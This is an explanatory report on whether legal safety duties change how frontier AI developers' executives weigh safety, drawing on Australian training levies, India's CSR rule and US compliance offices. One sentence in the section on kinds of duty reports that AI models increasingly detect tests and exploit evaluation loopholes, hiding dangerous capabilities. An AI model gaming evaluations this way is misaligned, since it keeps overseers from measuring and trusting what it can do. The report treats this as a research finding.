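# Whether mandatory safety requirements change how AI developers' top management prioritises safety

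## The question and how it could be answered

A mandated minimum is a duty that a government sets and every covered firm must meet. It may require firms to spend, report, plan, train staff, appoint someone or reach a standard. Governments have imposed such duties on banks, chemical plants and aircraft makers for decades, and have recently begun to impose them on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Checking whether a firm complies is fairly easy, but it is much harder to tell whether the duty changes what top management (the chief executive, the senior executives and the board of directors) decides when it has to give something up for safety. An activity's strategic standing is the weight it carries in such decisions. Spending is a poor measure of strategic standing, since a company can double its safety budget and still launch every product on the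 date its sales team chose.

One expectation is that a legal duty raises the standing of safety work inside the firm. Safety staff could cite the law when they ask for time, and colleagues who thought their work optional could come to accept it. This process, legitimation, gives safety staff more influence. Another expectation is budget-line treatment, in which the firm meets the duty at the lowest cost and leaves its other decisions unchanged. A related possibility is levelling down, in which firms that used to exceed the legal minimum cut their effort back to it. All three could happen at once in different firms, or under different kinds of duty.

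Few companies are frontier developers, meaning companies that train AI models above a legal threshold of computing power. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. These companies at first governed themselves through safety frameworks, which are published documents on how a developer assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. They described most risk management as still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the European Union's AI Act, with its accompanying code of practice, now bind frontier developers. Because these rules are new and apply to only about a dozen firms, researchers have little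 to measure, and most of the evidence has to come from industries that have had mandatory minimum standards for longer.

### How a duty could raise the standing of safety

Legitimation starts with pressure from outside the firm. DiMaggio and Powell (1983), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, argued that organisations were so similar because the state and the professions had replaced market competition as the main force shaping them. They described three pressures, which Boxenbaum and Jonsson (2017) also set out in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, a review of the later research. Coercive pressure comes from whoever has power over the firm, typically a state that demands a certain structure and punishes firms that lack it. Mimetic pressure comes from uncertainty, which leads managers who do not know what works to copy a firm that looks successful. Normative pressure comes from shared ideas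 of proper conduct, which professionals learn in training and carry from one employer to the next.

For safety, the sequence would run roughly as follows. A law requires the firm to have a safety plan or a safety officer, and the firm hires trained people to do the work. Those people follow professional standards as well as their boss's instructions, and they can cite the law when they disagree with the head of a product line. Competitors copy what the most admired firm does. After some years, executives see the safety review as part of running a proper company and stop asking what it costs.

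The last step is the doubtful one. DiMaggio and Powell set out to explain why firms adopt similar structures, but a firm can adopt a structure without giving it much weight in decisions. Even for the narrower claim that firms adopt similar structures, Boxenbaum and Jonsson concluded that after three decades it was still difficult to say how well the evidence supported it, because researchers measure similarity in different ways. They cite a study of British public bodies by Ashworth, Boyne and Delbridge, who found a high degree of similarity when they measured compliance with outside pressure and a much lower one when they measured convergence on a common practice. A 1992 study by the sociologist Lauren Edelman, also in their review, gives the legitimation view more support. It found that employment equity laws in the United States changed firms' structures and later their practice, although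 the firms had considerable influence over what counted as compliance.

A safety requirement might also change what executives spend their time on, even if none of them comes to respect safety more. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argues that people can attend to only a few issues at once and act on the ones they attend to. Which issues those are depends on their situation, which is largely determined by the firm's rules, positions, resources and procedures. He gives the example of a committee meeting, where the agenda and the length of the meeting determine which issues come up and how much energy goes into answering them. The venue also matters, since people who meet in a factory are more likely to talk about manufacturing. A law that put safety on the board's agenda every quarter could therefore change decisions even if every director kept the same values.

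To support the claim that situations steer behaviour, Ocasio relied on field experiments about litter by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People in a clean place littered less after they watched someone else drop litter, apparently because the sight reminded them of the norm. Car parks are very different from boardrooms, and the theory is equally consistent with a safety requirement having little effect on top management. A firm can assign the new duty to a compliance department whose reports circulate among specialists and never inform the decision to launch. Ocasio also distinguishes controlled attention from automatic attention, such as that of an experienced driver who changes gear without the thought a learner needs. An annual safety filing could well become just as automatic. Joseph et al. (2024), in *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm*,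 fairly call Ocasio's theory influential, but researchers can use it to decide where to look, not to predict what a given law will do.

### How a duty could leave decisions as they were

*Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) explains how an organisation can satisfy outsiders and carry on as before. Organisations need acceptance as well as efficiency, and they gain acceptance by having the departments, programmes and professionals that society expects. Those structures often get in the way of the work. Organisations resolve this conflict by decoupling, which means keeping the formal structures but ignoring them in daily decisions. Signs of decoupling include vague goals, missing data on results and inspections that have become ritual. Hospitals, in one of the paper's examples, try to ignore information on cure rates.

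Meyer and Rowan expected organisations to rely on ceremony where outsiders cannot easily judge the output. Safety is often hard to judge, since a year without an accident may reflect good work or good luck. Decoupling can happen even when staff are sincere. Meyer and Rowan insisted that the confidence people show in such organisations is "in no way fraudulent", because committed staff work hard, informally, to make things come out right. Decoupling also differs from treating safety as a budget line, where a firm does what the law demands but no more. A decoupled firm has a safety manual and a safety office, but its engineers work as though neither existed.

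Another risk is that managers will treat penalties as prices. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), the study usually cited as evidence, describes an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, but parents sometimes came late and a teacher had to stay behind. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Then six centres, chosen at random, introduced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for a delay of ten minutes or more. For comparison, a babysitter cost 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The other four centres changed nothing. At the start of week 17, the six centres dropped the fine without explanation.

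| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8 | 16 | 19 |
| Four centres without it | 10 | 9 | 8 |

Lateness doubled under the fine and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. The first is that parents had not known what would happen if they were late too often, and thought the centre might expel their child, but inferred from the fine that 10 shekels was the worst they had to fear. The second is that the fine changed what being late meant. Parents had seen a teacher's unpaid waiting as a kindness that decent people do not exploit, but once it had a price, they saw it as a service they could buy as often as was convenient.

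Both explanations apply to firms, but their consequences differ. If executives mainly learn from a modest statutory penalty that the regulator is mild, a credible threat of something harsher should restore their caution. If the penalty makes them see unsafe conduct as something they can pay for rather than as a moral question, their caution may stay low even after the penalty is removed. Either way, the result would be levelling down, because caution would fall most at firms that had been careful out of uncertainty or conscience.

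The analogy is limited because parents' lateness was a mild offence that was certain to be detected, and because a company that breaks a safety law may face lawsuits, bad press and departing staff as well as a penalty. Gneezy and Rustichini accepted that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. They also observed that many American day-care centres charge more, with fines proportional to the delay, and seem to have few late parents. The finding is strongest as evidence against penalties that are small, fixed and predictable.

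### Six signs of priority

Strategic standing is not directly visible, so a judgement about it has to rest on signs. Ocasio's list of what steers attention (agendas, positions, resources, rules) suggests most of these:

1. Time on the board agenda: how often and how long directors discuss safety, and whether they do so before a decision or after it.
2. Reporting line: whom the head of safety answers to, and whether that person can reach the board without going through the managers whose projects are under review.
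3. Authority to stop a project: whether safety staff can halt or delay work on their own word, and whether they have ever done it.
4. Resources beyond the minimum: the money, people and equipment that the firm provides over and above what the law demands.
5. Personal consequences for executives: whether a safety failure costs a named person pay, promotion or a job.
6. The choice made when safety conflicts with schedule or revenue: which one gives way.

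The sixth is the strongest because a real conflict forces top management to give up one thing for another. A firm can arrange the other five in advance without letting them affect its decisions. For example, its board could hear a safety report each quarter and still approve every launch. Ocasio uses Kenneth Andrews's older definition of strategy as the pattern of decisions that "determines and reveals" a company's objectives, and such a pattern is visible in conflicts.

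It is also the hardest sign to observe. Outsiders mostly learn of these conflicts after an accident or a leak. Executives who postpone a product because it does not work have an incentive to call the delay a safety measure. And a firm with a strong safety department may have few visible conflicts, because engineers drop the dangerous options early.

### Kinds of duty

Laws differ in what they ask for, and therefore in how a firm bent on budget-line treatment would respond.

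| Kind of duty | What the firm must do | A cheap way to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | Spend a set sum or share on an activity | Relabel money it already spends |
| Reporting | Disclose risks, emissions or incidents | Read the definitions narrowly and file the form |
| Planning | Analyse its own risks and write a plan | Write the plan and shelve it |
| Training | Put staff through instruction | Buy a short standard course |
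| Appointing an officer | Give someone formal responsibility | Give the title to someone without power |
| Personal accountability | Name an executive or director who answers for a failure | Document every step so that no blame sticks |
| Performance standard | Reach a measured result | Reach the figure and go no further |

Performance standards leave the least room for decoupling, because the regulator checks the result and can ignore the paperwork. But they need a trustworthy measure, and no good one exists yet for AI. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities can go undetected before release. This gives lawmakers a practical reason to require planning and reporting instead.

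The kind of duty also affects which evidence is useful. If the law requires a safety officer with access to the board, that reporting line shows only that the firm complied. Evidence of how top management prioritises safety must then come from decisions the law leaves to the firm.

### Why the evidence is hard to read

Gneezy and Rustichini could attribute the extra lateness to the fine because they chose the six fined centres at random and compared them with four others. Legislatures, by contrast, tend to act after a scandal or disaster, which also frightens directors, brings in new managers and leads to lawsuits. If researchers simply compare the years before and after a law, they will wrongly attribute the effects of these other changes to the law.

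Selection causes a different error. Firms that already meet a proposed standard have little to lose from it and may gain if it burdens their rivals, so they often support the law and help to shape it. Perfect compliance on the first day is then no evidence that the law changed what firms do. A dozen companies were already publishing or updating safety frameworks in 2025, so a later finding that every frontier developer has one would be almost no evidence that a legal duty to have one had an effect. The opposite error can occur when firms change early because they expect a law and a researcher counts the change as voluntary.

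Many studies of management priorities use surveys, which record what managers say. Meyer and Rowan argued that the organisations most dependent on outside approval make the most elaborate displays of confidence and good faith, and try hardest to avoid inspection. A manager in such a firm may sincerely report that safety comes first even if it does not. Documents written for another purpose, such as board minutes or internal messages later obtained by a court or an investigator, deserve more trust, although they come disproportionately from firms where something went wrong.

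Better comparisons are sometimes possible. A law may cover firms above a certain size but not those just below it, or take effect in some places years before others. Occasionally a government repeals a duty, as the Haifa centres dropped their fine, and researchers can see which safety work continues. Firms should keep the work that had become accepted internally and soon cut back what they did only to comply with the law.

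## Compulsory spending on training in Australia and on social projects in India

A requirement to spend a set amount is the simplest kind of mandated minimum. From 1990 to 1996, Australia's Training Guarantee required all but the smallest employers to spend a fixed share of their wage bill on training. Since 2014, India has required large companies to spend 2% of their profits on social projects. Both laws are relevant to safety requirements because executives can put off training and social projects, as they can safety work, when money or time is short. The Australian law also openly aimed to change managers' attitudes, and the Indian law brought social projects before a board committee.

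### How the Training Guarantee worked

Before 1990, Australian employers had no formal duty to train anyone, according to the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *Training Australia's Workers* (1995). The usual argument for imposing one, as Hampson describes it in *Training Reform*, is that employers lose their investment when trained workers leave for a competitor. Each employer therefore does better to hire people whom others have trained, and together they train too few. In 1987 the unions proposed that employers pay a levy into a national fund. Employers could recover at most 80% of their contribution, and only after their employees and unions had agreed that the training was genuine. The Labor government chose a much weaker scheme, in which employers could keep the money if they spent it on training, and the tax office handled collection.

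The Parliament of Australia's *Training Guarantee (Administration) Act 1990* covered employers with annual payrolls of A$200,000 or more, a threshold that rose each year with average earnings. Most accounts give the rate as 1.5% of payroll. In fact the rate was 1% for the first two financial years, which began in July 1990 and July 1991, and 1.5% only from July 1992. An employer that spent too little had to pay the tax office the difference, which the Act called the shortfall:

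shortfall = (minimum rate × annual payroll) − net spending on eligible training

The shortfall could not fall below zero, and employers had to subtract any training subsidies or reimbursements from their spending.

A company with a payroll of A$10 million had to spend at least A$100,000 on eligible training in each of the first two years and A$150,000 a year after that. If it spent A$90,000 every year, it owed A$10,000 for 1990–91 and A$60,000 for 1992–93. If it instead spent A$260,000 in 1992–93, it owed nothing for that year but gained nothing under the Act for the extra A$110,000. Once an employer's payroll reached the threshold, the rate applied to the whole payroll. In the first year, an employer with a payroll of A$199,000 therefore had no duty, while one with a payroll of A$200,000 had to spend A$2,000 on eligible training or pay the shortfall.

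Only "structured" training counted towards the minimum. A suitably qualified or experienced person had to design or approve the programme, and the employer had to identify the skills, the method and the expected results before it began. Training on the job qualified if it included periods of instruction, but ordinary work experience under general supervision did not. The rules on costs were much looser, and employers could count trainees' wages, travel, meals, accommodation and child care, rent for training rooms, and even the cost of accounting systems for tracking the training. A company that already ran courses could therefore meet part of its minimum without training any more people, by writing down objectives in advance and adding up costs it had never recorded.

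The Act's stated objects also included "accelerating change in industry perceptions of the value of employment related training", so legitimising training was a declared purpose of the law.

Enforcement did little to help. Hampson writes that some employers paid the charge and trained as they had before, while others exploited the loosely applied rules, and that much bogus training passed as genuine. Poor policing was one reason the government abandoned the scheme. It announced the suspension in its policy paper "Working Nation" on 4 May 1994 and again in that month's budget, according to a speaker in the Australian Capital Territory's assembly (ACT Hansard, 1994). The Parliament of Australia's *Training Guarantee (Suspension) Act 1994* set the rate at 0% for the two financial years from July 1994, when the full 1.5% rate had applied for only two years. After a change of government, the Parliament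 of Australia's *Education and Training Legislation Amendment Act 1996* repealed the scheme in June 1996.

### What happened to training

The statistics bureau surveyed employers about their training expenditure in the July–September quarter of 1989, 1990, 1993 and 1996. Smith and Billett (2004), in *Mechanisms for increasing employer contributions to training*, a review of policies in Australia and abroad, reproduce the results:

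| July–September quarter | 1989 | 1990 | 1993 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers reporting training expenditure | 22% | 24% | 25% | 18% |
| Share of payroll spent, all employers | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Share of payroll spent, private sector | 1.7% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| Share of payroll spent, public sector | 3.3% | 3.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Average training hours per employee | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

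Spending on training rose while the duty was in force and fell after the government suspended it, which at first sight suggests that the law worked. Nearly all of the rise came from private employers, who had been spending less. Cully and Richardson, quoted by Smith and Billett, drew roughly that conclusion. They blamed the later decline on short-term self-interest and thought that smaller employers had cut back in the hope of relying on training provided by others.

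The timing only partly fits the scheme. The largest rise in the private sector, from 1.7% to 2.2% of payroll, came between the 1989 survey and the July–September 1990 survey, which covered the scheme's first three months. Employers may have prepared early, since the law was discussed well before it took effect, or they may have begun to keep better records. The 1989 survey was also a pilot. Only one survey, in 1993, took place while the 1.5% rate was in force, and there were none between 1993 and 1996. The figures therefore cannot show whether spending fell when the government suspended the charge, a year earlier or two years later.

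Training hours give a further reason for doubt, because hours per employee rose by about 2% between 1989 and 1993, while the share of payroll spent on training rose by about a third. Courses may have become more expensive, or employers may have started counting costs they had always had, which the Act rewarded them for doing. Either way, the rise in spending is a poor measure of how much more employees were learning.

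Australia also had no comparison group, because the law applied to the whole country at once. There was a recession in the early 1990s, and employers and unions were rewriting pay agreements to link wages to skills, which gave firms another reason to train. Average private spending in 1989 was already above the 1.5% minimum that the law would eventually set. A great many small employers reported no training at all, but many of them had payrolls below the law's threshold.

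Other surveys by the same bureau do not match the expenditure figures. When it asked workers rather than employers, the share who had taken an in-house course fell from 34.9% in 1989 to 31.3% in 1993, before recovering to 33% in 1997. In-house courses are close to what the law meant by structured training, but attendance at them moved in the opposite direction to reported spending. Attendance at external courses rose throughout and had doubled by 1997, after the scheme had ended. The share trained on the job did roughly follow the scheme, rising from 71.8% to 81.8% and then falling to 71.6%.

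*Industry training* (Smith and Freeland, 2002) explains part of the disagreement. The expenditure survey covered a single quarter and used a strict definition of structured training, which excluded most of what people learn on the job. It found that 17.7% of employers gave structured training in 1996, while another survey that covered a full year found 35%. The Training Guarantee gave employers a reason to record training they had previously ignored, so the proportion of training that the expenditure survey missed may have changed with the law. If so, the trend in its results partly reflects changes in recording rather than in training.

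Researchers have mostly judged the scheme harshly. Baker (1994), in *Training down under*, wrote that the levy had not been very successful. Smith and Billett found little firm evidence that the levy caused much of the increase up to 1993, or that its suspension caused the later fall. The levy may have raised spending somewhat, but nobody has shown by how much, or whether employees learned more as a result.

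### Training on the board's agenda, as a cost

There is less evidence on how the law affected management than on how it affected spending, but it is more favourable to the law. Smith and Billett report three positive effects, citing *The Training Guarantee, a good idea gone wrong* by the Australian researcher Teicher (1995). Employers had to record their training, which made managers more accountable for providing it and gave them information with which to evaluate it. Training also gained status inside firms, so managers could connect it more deliberately with what the business needed.

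Smith and Billett also interviewed people from Australian business and training organisations. Some felt that the scheme had effectively put training on the agendas of senior management and boards, and that the government might have done better to reform it than to abolish it. Time on the board's agenda is the only one of the six signs of priority for which there is direct testimony from the Australian case. However, the interviewees were recalling a scheme that had ended years before, and many of them worked in training, which gave them a reason to remember it favourably. Nobody compared board agendas from before and after 1990.

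According to the same study, however, the scheme drew employers' attention to the cost of training and did little to encourage them to see it as an investment, because it required them to spend a set amount and collected any shortfall as a tax. Smith and Billett thought this was a lasting effect of the scheme. A firm can add up the cost of a course from its invoices and payroll, but the benefit appears later, in faster work or fewer mistakes, and few firms try to measure it.

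Both accounts can be true. The records that made managers accountable were records of spending, so a board that discussed training because of the law would have had a cost figure and a legal minimum to compare it with. Directors would naturally have asked whether the company had reached 1.5%. Ocasio's theory of attention would predict that the new agenda item affected decisions, but which decisions it affected would depend partly on how the issue was presented to the board. A director who asks whether the company has spent enough to avoid a charge is both attending to training and treating it as a budget line.

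Small firms had even less reason to look further. Employers complained that the paperwork cost more than it was worth, and Smith and Billett report a widespread belief that many small enterprises paid the charge instead. For a business with a payroll of A$250,000, the minimum training spend in the first year was A$2,500. The owner could easily decide that saving this sum was not worth the hours needed to document a course. The charge then worked much like the fine at the Haifa day-care centres.

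However, there is some evidence that attitudes changed. Among metal manufacturers surveyed in both 1989 and 1992, employers became more likely to say that training was their responsibility. Most nevertheless opposed the scheme, citing its administrative cost and its failure to deal with quality. They seem to have accepted the norm behind the law but not the law itself. This is a modest success for legitimation, although employers could say that training was their responsibility without acting on it.

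Employers' stated reasons for training suggest that the law was a secondary influence. Smith and Freeland report that employers who had increased structured training in 1996 most often attributed the increase to technological change (32%), followed by changes in management practice (25%) and quality control (21%). Regulations and industry pay agreements together came to 18%. The charge had been suspended for some time by then, so this figure probably understates its earlier influence. Smith and Freeland also describe a survey of 3,500 businesses in which the link between training and business strategy appeared to be the most important factor in how much firms trained. Top management prioritised training when they thought it served their own plans, and a minimum spending requirement could not give them such plans.

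### Did generous employers cut back?

Critics of the Training Guarantee said at the time that it led some firms to cut their training to the legal minimum, particularly during the recession. This is plausible, because the law gave finance directors looking for savings an official figure to cite, which they had not had before 1990. If their company spent 3% of payroll on training, they could ask why it should spend twice what Parliament thought necessary.

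Smith and Billett found little evidence that firms spending more than the minimum reduced their spending towards it. The share of payroll that private employers spent on training continued to rise until 1993 and remained well above the minimum, which would be surprising if generous firms had cut back on a large scale. But the average could have risen even if some high-spending firms spent less, provided that low-spending firms added more than the others cut. The national series does not follow individual companies over time or separate those that began above the minimum from those that began below it, so it cannot show whether some firms levelled down.

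The metal industry survey comes closer. It covered 66 companies in 1989 and, three years later, 43 of the 58 still in business. The lowest levels of spending had risen, as the law intended, but the range had also narrowed. This could have happened because the most generous firms cut their spending towards the minimum, or because only the lowest spenders moved up. A recession that had closed eight of the original companies could also have caused any cuts in training budgets. Levelling down in Australia has therefore been neither proved nor disproved.

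The Australian Parliament eventually gave employers a reason to spend more than the minimum. The *Training Guarantee (Administration) Amendment Act 1994* let a company that exceeded its requirement carry the excess forward and set it against a shortfall in either of the next two years. The A$10 million company that spent A$260,000 would have had A$110,000 in credit. This rewarded the company for its extra spending, but it also let the company spend only A$40,000 the following year without owing a charge. The amendment received assent in April 1994 and the scheme was suspended in June, so no one learned which effect was larger.

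### Levies in Singapore and Malaysia

The Training Guarantee was meant to get nearly every employer to spend more on nearly any kind of job-related training. Singapore's Skills Development Fund had a much narrower purpose. Employers paid a levy of 1% of salary, or S$2 if that was more, for each worker who earned less than S$1,500 a month. They could recover the cost of approved courses, most of which brought workers with little schooling up to primary or secondary level. Employers stopped paying the levy for workers who gained skills and moved above the wage ceiling. According to Smith and Billett, the fund considerably increased training for low-skilled workers, and employers' overall investment in training reached 3.6% of wages and salaries.

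Malaysia set up a similar scheme, the Human Resource Development Fund, in 1993. Employers paid 1% of their monthly payroll and could claim back the cost of approved programmes, up to the amount they had paid in. The fund began with large manufacturers and later took in smaller firms and other industries. Many employers treated the levy as a tax and did not comply with its intent. The scheme also left out migrant workers, so skills remained low on plantations and building sites, where many of them worked.

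Smith and Billett attribute Singapore's success largely to targeting. But Malaysia's levy was targeted too, at industries that mattered to the government's economic plans. The difference may be that Singapore charged the levy on particular workers, so an employer could see which people to train and how training them would affect the bill. Malaysia charged it on the whole payroll, which weakened the link between any one course and the levy. Singapore was also a small, tightly regulated economy where, by Smith and Billett's account, employers shared the government's vision of the country's future. The levy may have succeeded there because employers already agreed with it, in which case other governments would gain little by copying its design.

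Elsewhere, compulsory levies have a mixed record. French firms with more than ten workers had to spend 1.5% of their wage bill on further training, yet by a European measure they spent 1.3% of wages and salaries on training in 1999. Australian employers, who no longer had such a duty, spent the same share in 2002 on a roughly comparable basis. Large South Korean employers were already training a good deal, and a later levy-funded subsidy scheme mostly gave them a windfall. These comparisons cover spending or participation, and none shows what boards decided when training conflicted with production.

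### India's 2% rule

Since April 2014, Section 135 of India's Companies Act 2013 has required certain companies to spend money on corporate social responsibility and to involve their boards. It covers any company with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, a turnover of at least 10 billion rupees or a net profit of at least 50 million rupees. These companies must spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on projects such as schools, health care, sanitation or environmental protection. Activities in the normal course of business do not count, nor do projects that benefit only a company's own employees, so it is harder for Indian companies than it was for Australian ones to meet the requirement by relabelling what they were already doing.

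The board must normally set up a committee of at least three directors, one of them independent of management, to recommend a policy and a budget and to monitor the projects. At first, a company that spent less than 2% only had to explain why in the board's annual report, an arrangement lawyers call "comply or explain".

*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2018) uses company accounts from before and after the law took effect to compare changes in spending at firms that the law covered with changes at firms that it did not. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes influences that affect both groups equally, such as a good year for the economy. It assumes that spending in the two groups would have moved in parallel without the law. The law significantly increased social spending. Firms that had been spending less than 2% spent more,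 but large firms that had been spending more than 2% reduced their spending.

That reduction is the clearest evidence of levelling down in either country, because it groups firms by their initial spending. There are other possible explanations, however. A company may have been in the high-spending group because of one unusual year, perhaps when it built a hospital, and would have spent less afterwards even without the law. The legal definition of social spending was also new, and some of what companies had previously reported voluntarily may not have qualified. Comparing these companies with firms outside the law makes these explanations less likely but cannot rule them out, because the law's thresholds mean that covered firms are larger or more profitable.

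If the finding holds, the companies that had been most generous became less so, even though the law required covered companies to put social spending on the board's agenda. The 2% figure gave their committees a convenient new benchmark for what Parliament considered enough.

India later made the duty much harder to avoid. Since January 2021, a company that does not spend the full amount has had six months from the end of the financial year to transfer the remainder to a fund named in the Act. Unspent money meant for a continuing project instead goes into a separate bank account within 30 days, and the company has three more years to spend it. A company that fails to transfer the money faces a penalty of twice the amount or 10 million rupees, whichever is less, and each officer responsible faces a penalty of up to 200,000 rupees. Companies that spend more than 2% can now deduct the excess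 from what they must spend in the next three years, much as Australia allowed in 1994.

These changes came after the period that Dharmapala and Khanna studied, so the cuts they found took place when a firm that missed the target only had to explain why. The day-care experiment cannot account for those cuts, because there was not yet a fine that firms could treat as a price. The official target alone seems to have been enough to prompt them. The penalties should raise spending among companies that used to fall short, but they give a company already above 2% no new reason to stay there. Such a company may carry forward its excess, but it benefits from doing so only if it later spends less.

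### Why the two countries differ

Part of the difference between the Indian and Australian results probably comes from how spending was measured. In India, researchers could see what each company spent and group companies by how much they had spent earlier. The Australian figures are averages over employers of all sizes, including many that the law did not cover, and Australian firms had an incentive to record more of the training they already did. A company could have cut its real training from 3% of payroll to 2.5% and still reported no change, because it now counted wages and travel that it used to leave out. If there was moderate levelling down in Australia, the official statistics would not have shown it.

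The two kinds of spending also benefit a company in different ways. Training makes its own workers more productive, so a firm that cuts training to the minimum may soon have nobody who can operate its machines properly. This risk limits how far managers will cut, whatever the law says. A school or a clinic mainly benefits people outside the company. The company gains largely in reputation, and a voluntary gift improves its reputation more than the same gift made under a legal duty. Once every large competitor also had to spend 2%, a company that spent 3% stood out less, and its directors had a weaker case for the extra 1%.

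Some safety work is in a company's own interest. A chemical company that prevents explosions protects its own plant and staff, and would lose heavily if it cut that effort to a legal minimum that was too low. Other safety work mostly protects strangers, or guards against a disaster no executive expects during their own tenure, and it depends more on reputation and conscience. The Indian result is the more relevant warning for this second kind of work, where a modest legal minimum could lead the companies that had been doing the most to do less.

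## Compliance offices and compulsory training under United States employment discrimination law

Unlike the Australian and Indian companies, which knew how much they had to spend, American employers after 1964 knew only that they must not discriminate, and Congress had not defined discrimination. They responded by hiring specialists, opening equal-opportunity offices, writing policies and sending managers on courses. Larger employers also had to report the make-up of their workforce to the government every year, so researchers can check which of these measures changed it.

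### How a vague duty produced compliance offices

At the start of the 1960s, an American firm could legally bar women from management. Dobbin and Kalev (2021) describe two measures that changed the law. In 1961 President Kennedy ordered firms with federal contracts to take "affirmative action" to end race discrimination. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 then banned discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin at nearly all private employers. Firms changed little at first.

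Enforcement was weak in the early years. The new Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate complaints and try to broker a settlement, but it could not sue until 1972. Employers also did not know what compliance required, and no set of personnel practices could prove that a firm did not discriminate. Lauren Edelman argued in a 1992 article that firms had to decide what "discrimination" meant and measure their own compliance because the Act left the term undefined, according to a summary in *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations. Kalev and Dobbin (2006), in *Enforcement of Civil Rights Law in Private Workplaces*, contrast this with laws on minimum wages and maximum hours, where compliance is much easier to judge.

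Federal contractors had more specific duties. From 1971, those with at least 50 workers and $50,000 in contracts had to write an annual affirmative action plan, in which they analysed their workforce and set goals and a timetable for the representation of women and minorities. They also had to put someone in charge of the programme. The rule, quoted in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006), required that this person have "the authority, resources, support of and access to top management" needed to run it. Through this requirement, the government was trying to raise the compliance officer's standing directly.

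However, contractors did not have to file their plans, and 7% of those in Kalev and Dobbin's sample never wrote one. Jonathan Leonard, whose research they review, found that employers virtually never met their goals. Employers that set higher goals still made more progress, so a plan could influence hiring even when the firm missed its targets.

The first full-time equal-opportunity posts appeared at large military contractors after Kennedy's order. According to Kelly and Dobbin's *How Affirmative Action Became Diversity Management*, many more employers hired specialists in the 1970s because enforcement was active and they were unsure what would satisfy the government. Much of the specialists' importance came from the vagueness of the law, since executives needed someone to tell them how to comply.

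### From a visible office to evidence in court

Edelman's theory of legal endogeneity is that organisations come to shape the meaning of the laws meant to control them. *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) sets out the steps. An employer that faces an ambiguous law creates visible structures, such as an equal-opportunity office, a grievance procedure or a written policy. Other employers do the same, until these structures are a normal part of a well-run firm. Employment lawyers reassure their clients that the structures will protect them from liability. Managers also redescribe the law's purpose in their own terms, so that "diversity" comes to include styles of dress and racism is treated as a failure of communication.

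When an employee sues, the firm's lawyers present its compliance office and policies as signs of good faith. Many judges find this argument natural, since most federal judges have held senior positions in organisations or represented large ones. Over time, judges come to treat the existence of such offices and policies as evidence that the firm did not discriminate, although no federal anti-discrimination statute explicitly requires them. Some disputes never reach court, because employees and their lawyers may also believe that a firm with a formal procedure has complied with the law.

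If the theory is right, executives have a strong reason to open a compliance office and little reason to give it power. An office that never blocks a promotion would be as useful in court as one that often does, and would cause less trouble. Krieger and colleagues cite several earlier studies of firms that created such offices but gave them no real authority over discriminatory behaviour, a clear case of decoupling.

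Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory's claims about judges. They took a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999 and recorded whether the judge mentioned the employer's structures, treated them as relevant, and deferred to them. Deference meant inferring that there had been no discrimination without examining whether the structure was adequate or effective. Deference became more common over the period, as the structures spread.

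Judges deferred most when the employee had little power, and when the law required them to rule on something they could not observe, such as an employer's intent. A judge cannot see why a manager passed someone over, but can check whether the company has a formal evaluation procedure. Safety regulators often cannot measure safety itself, so they face a similar temptation to rely on formal procedures.

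Using the same data, Krieger and colleagues found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred to their structures. The association was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so it does not simply reflect conservative judges looking for a reason to side with employers. It may still overstate the effect of deference, because a judge who thought the employee's evidence was weak might have mentioned the company's policy as one more reason for a decision already made. Opinions record how judges justify their rulings, so the studies cannot show how many cases would have ended differently without such a policy.

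### What changed who became a manager

A structure that judges accept too readily could still do some good. Kalev and colleagues tested this with data on 708 private workplaces from 1971 to 2002. They combined annual workforce reports with a survey that asked personnel managers when their workplace had adopted each of seven programmes. They measured the shares of managers who were white men, white women, black women and black men, and compared each workplace with itself before and after it adopted a programme. They adjusted for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year, and for size, lawsuits, the local labour force and many other factors.

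They measured the results in odds. If a proportion *p* of managers belong to a group, the odds for that group are *p* / (1 − *p*). The statistical model estimates a coefficient *b* for each programme, which converts into a percentage change in the odds:

change in odds = (e^*b* − 1) × 100%

For diversity committees and black women, *b* was 0.242, which gives an increase of 27%. The table covers all seven programmes but omits estimates that were not statistically significant.

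| Change in the odds of being a manager after adoption | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity as part of managers' evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee or task force | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
| Networking programme | +8% | – | −9% |
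| Mentoring programme | – | +24% | – |

Committees and full-time staff were the only measures followed by gains for all three groups. Kalev and colleagues class both, along with affirmative action plans, as ways of making someone responsible for results. Training was not followed by gains for any of the groups.

The changes were small in absolute terms. In the average workplace that set up a committee, black women rose from 1.4% to 1.8% of managers, and white women from 23% to about 26%. How widely the programmes were used also had little to do with how well they worked. By 2002, 39% of the workplaces had diversity training, but only 19% had a committee and 11% had full-time staff.

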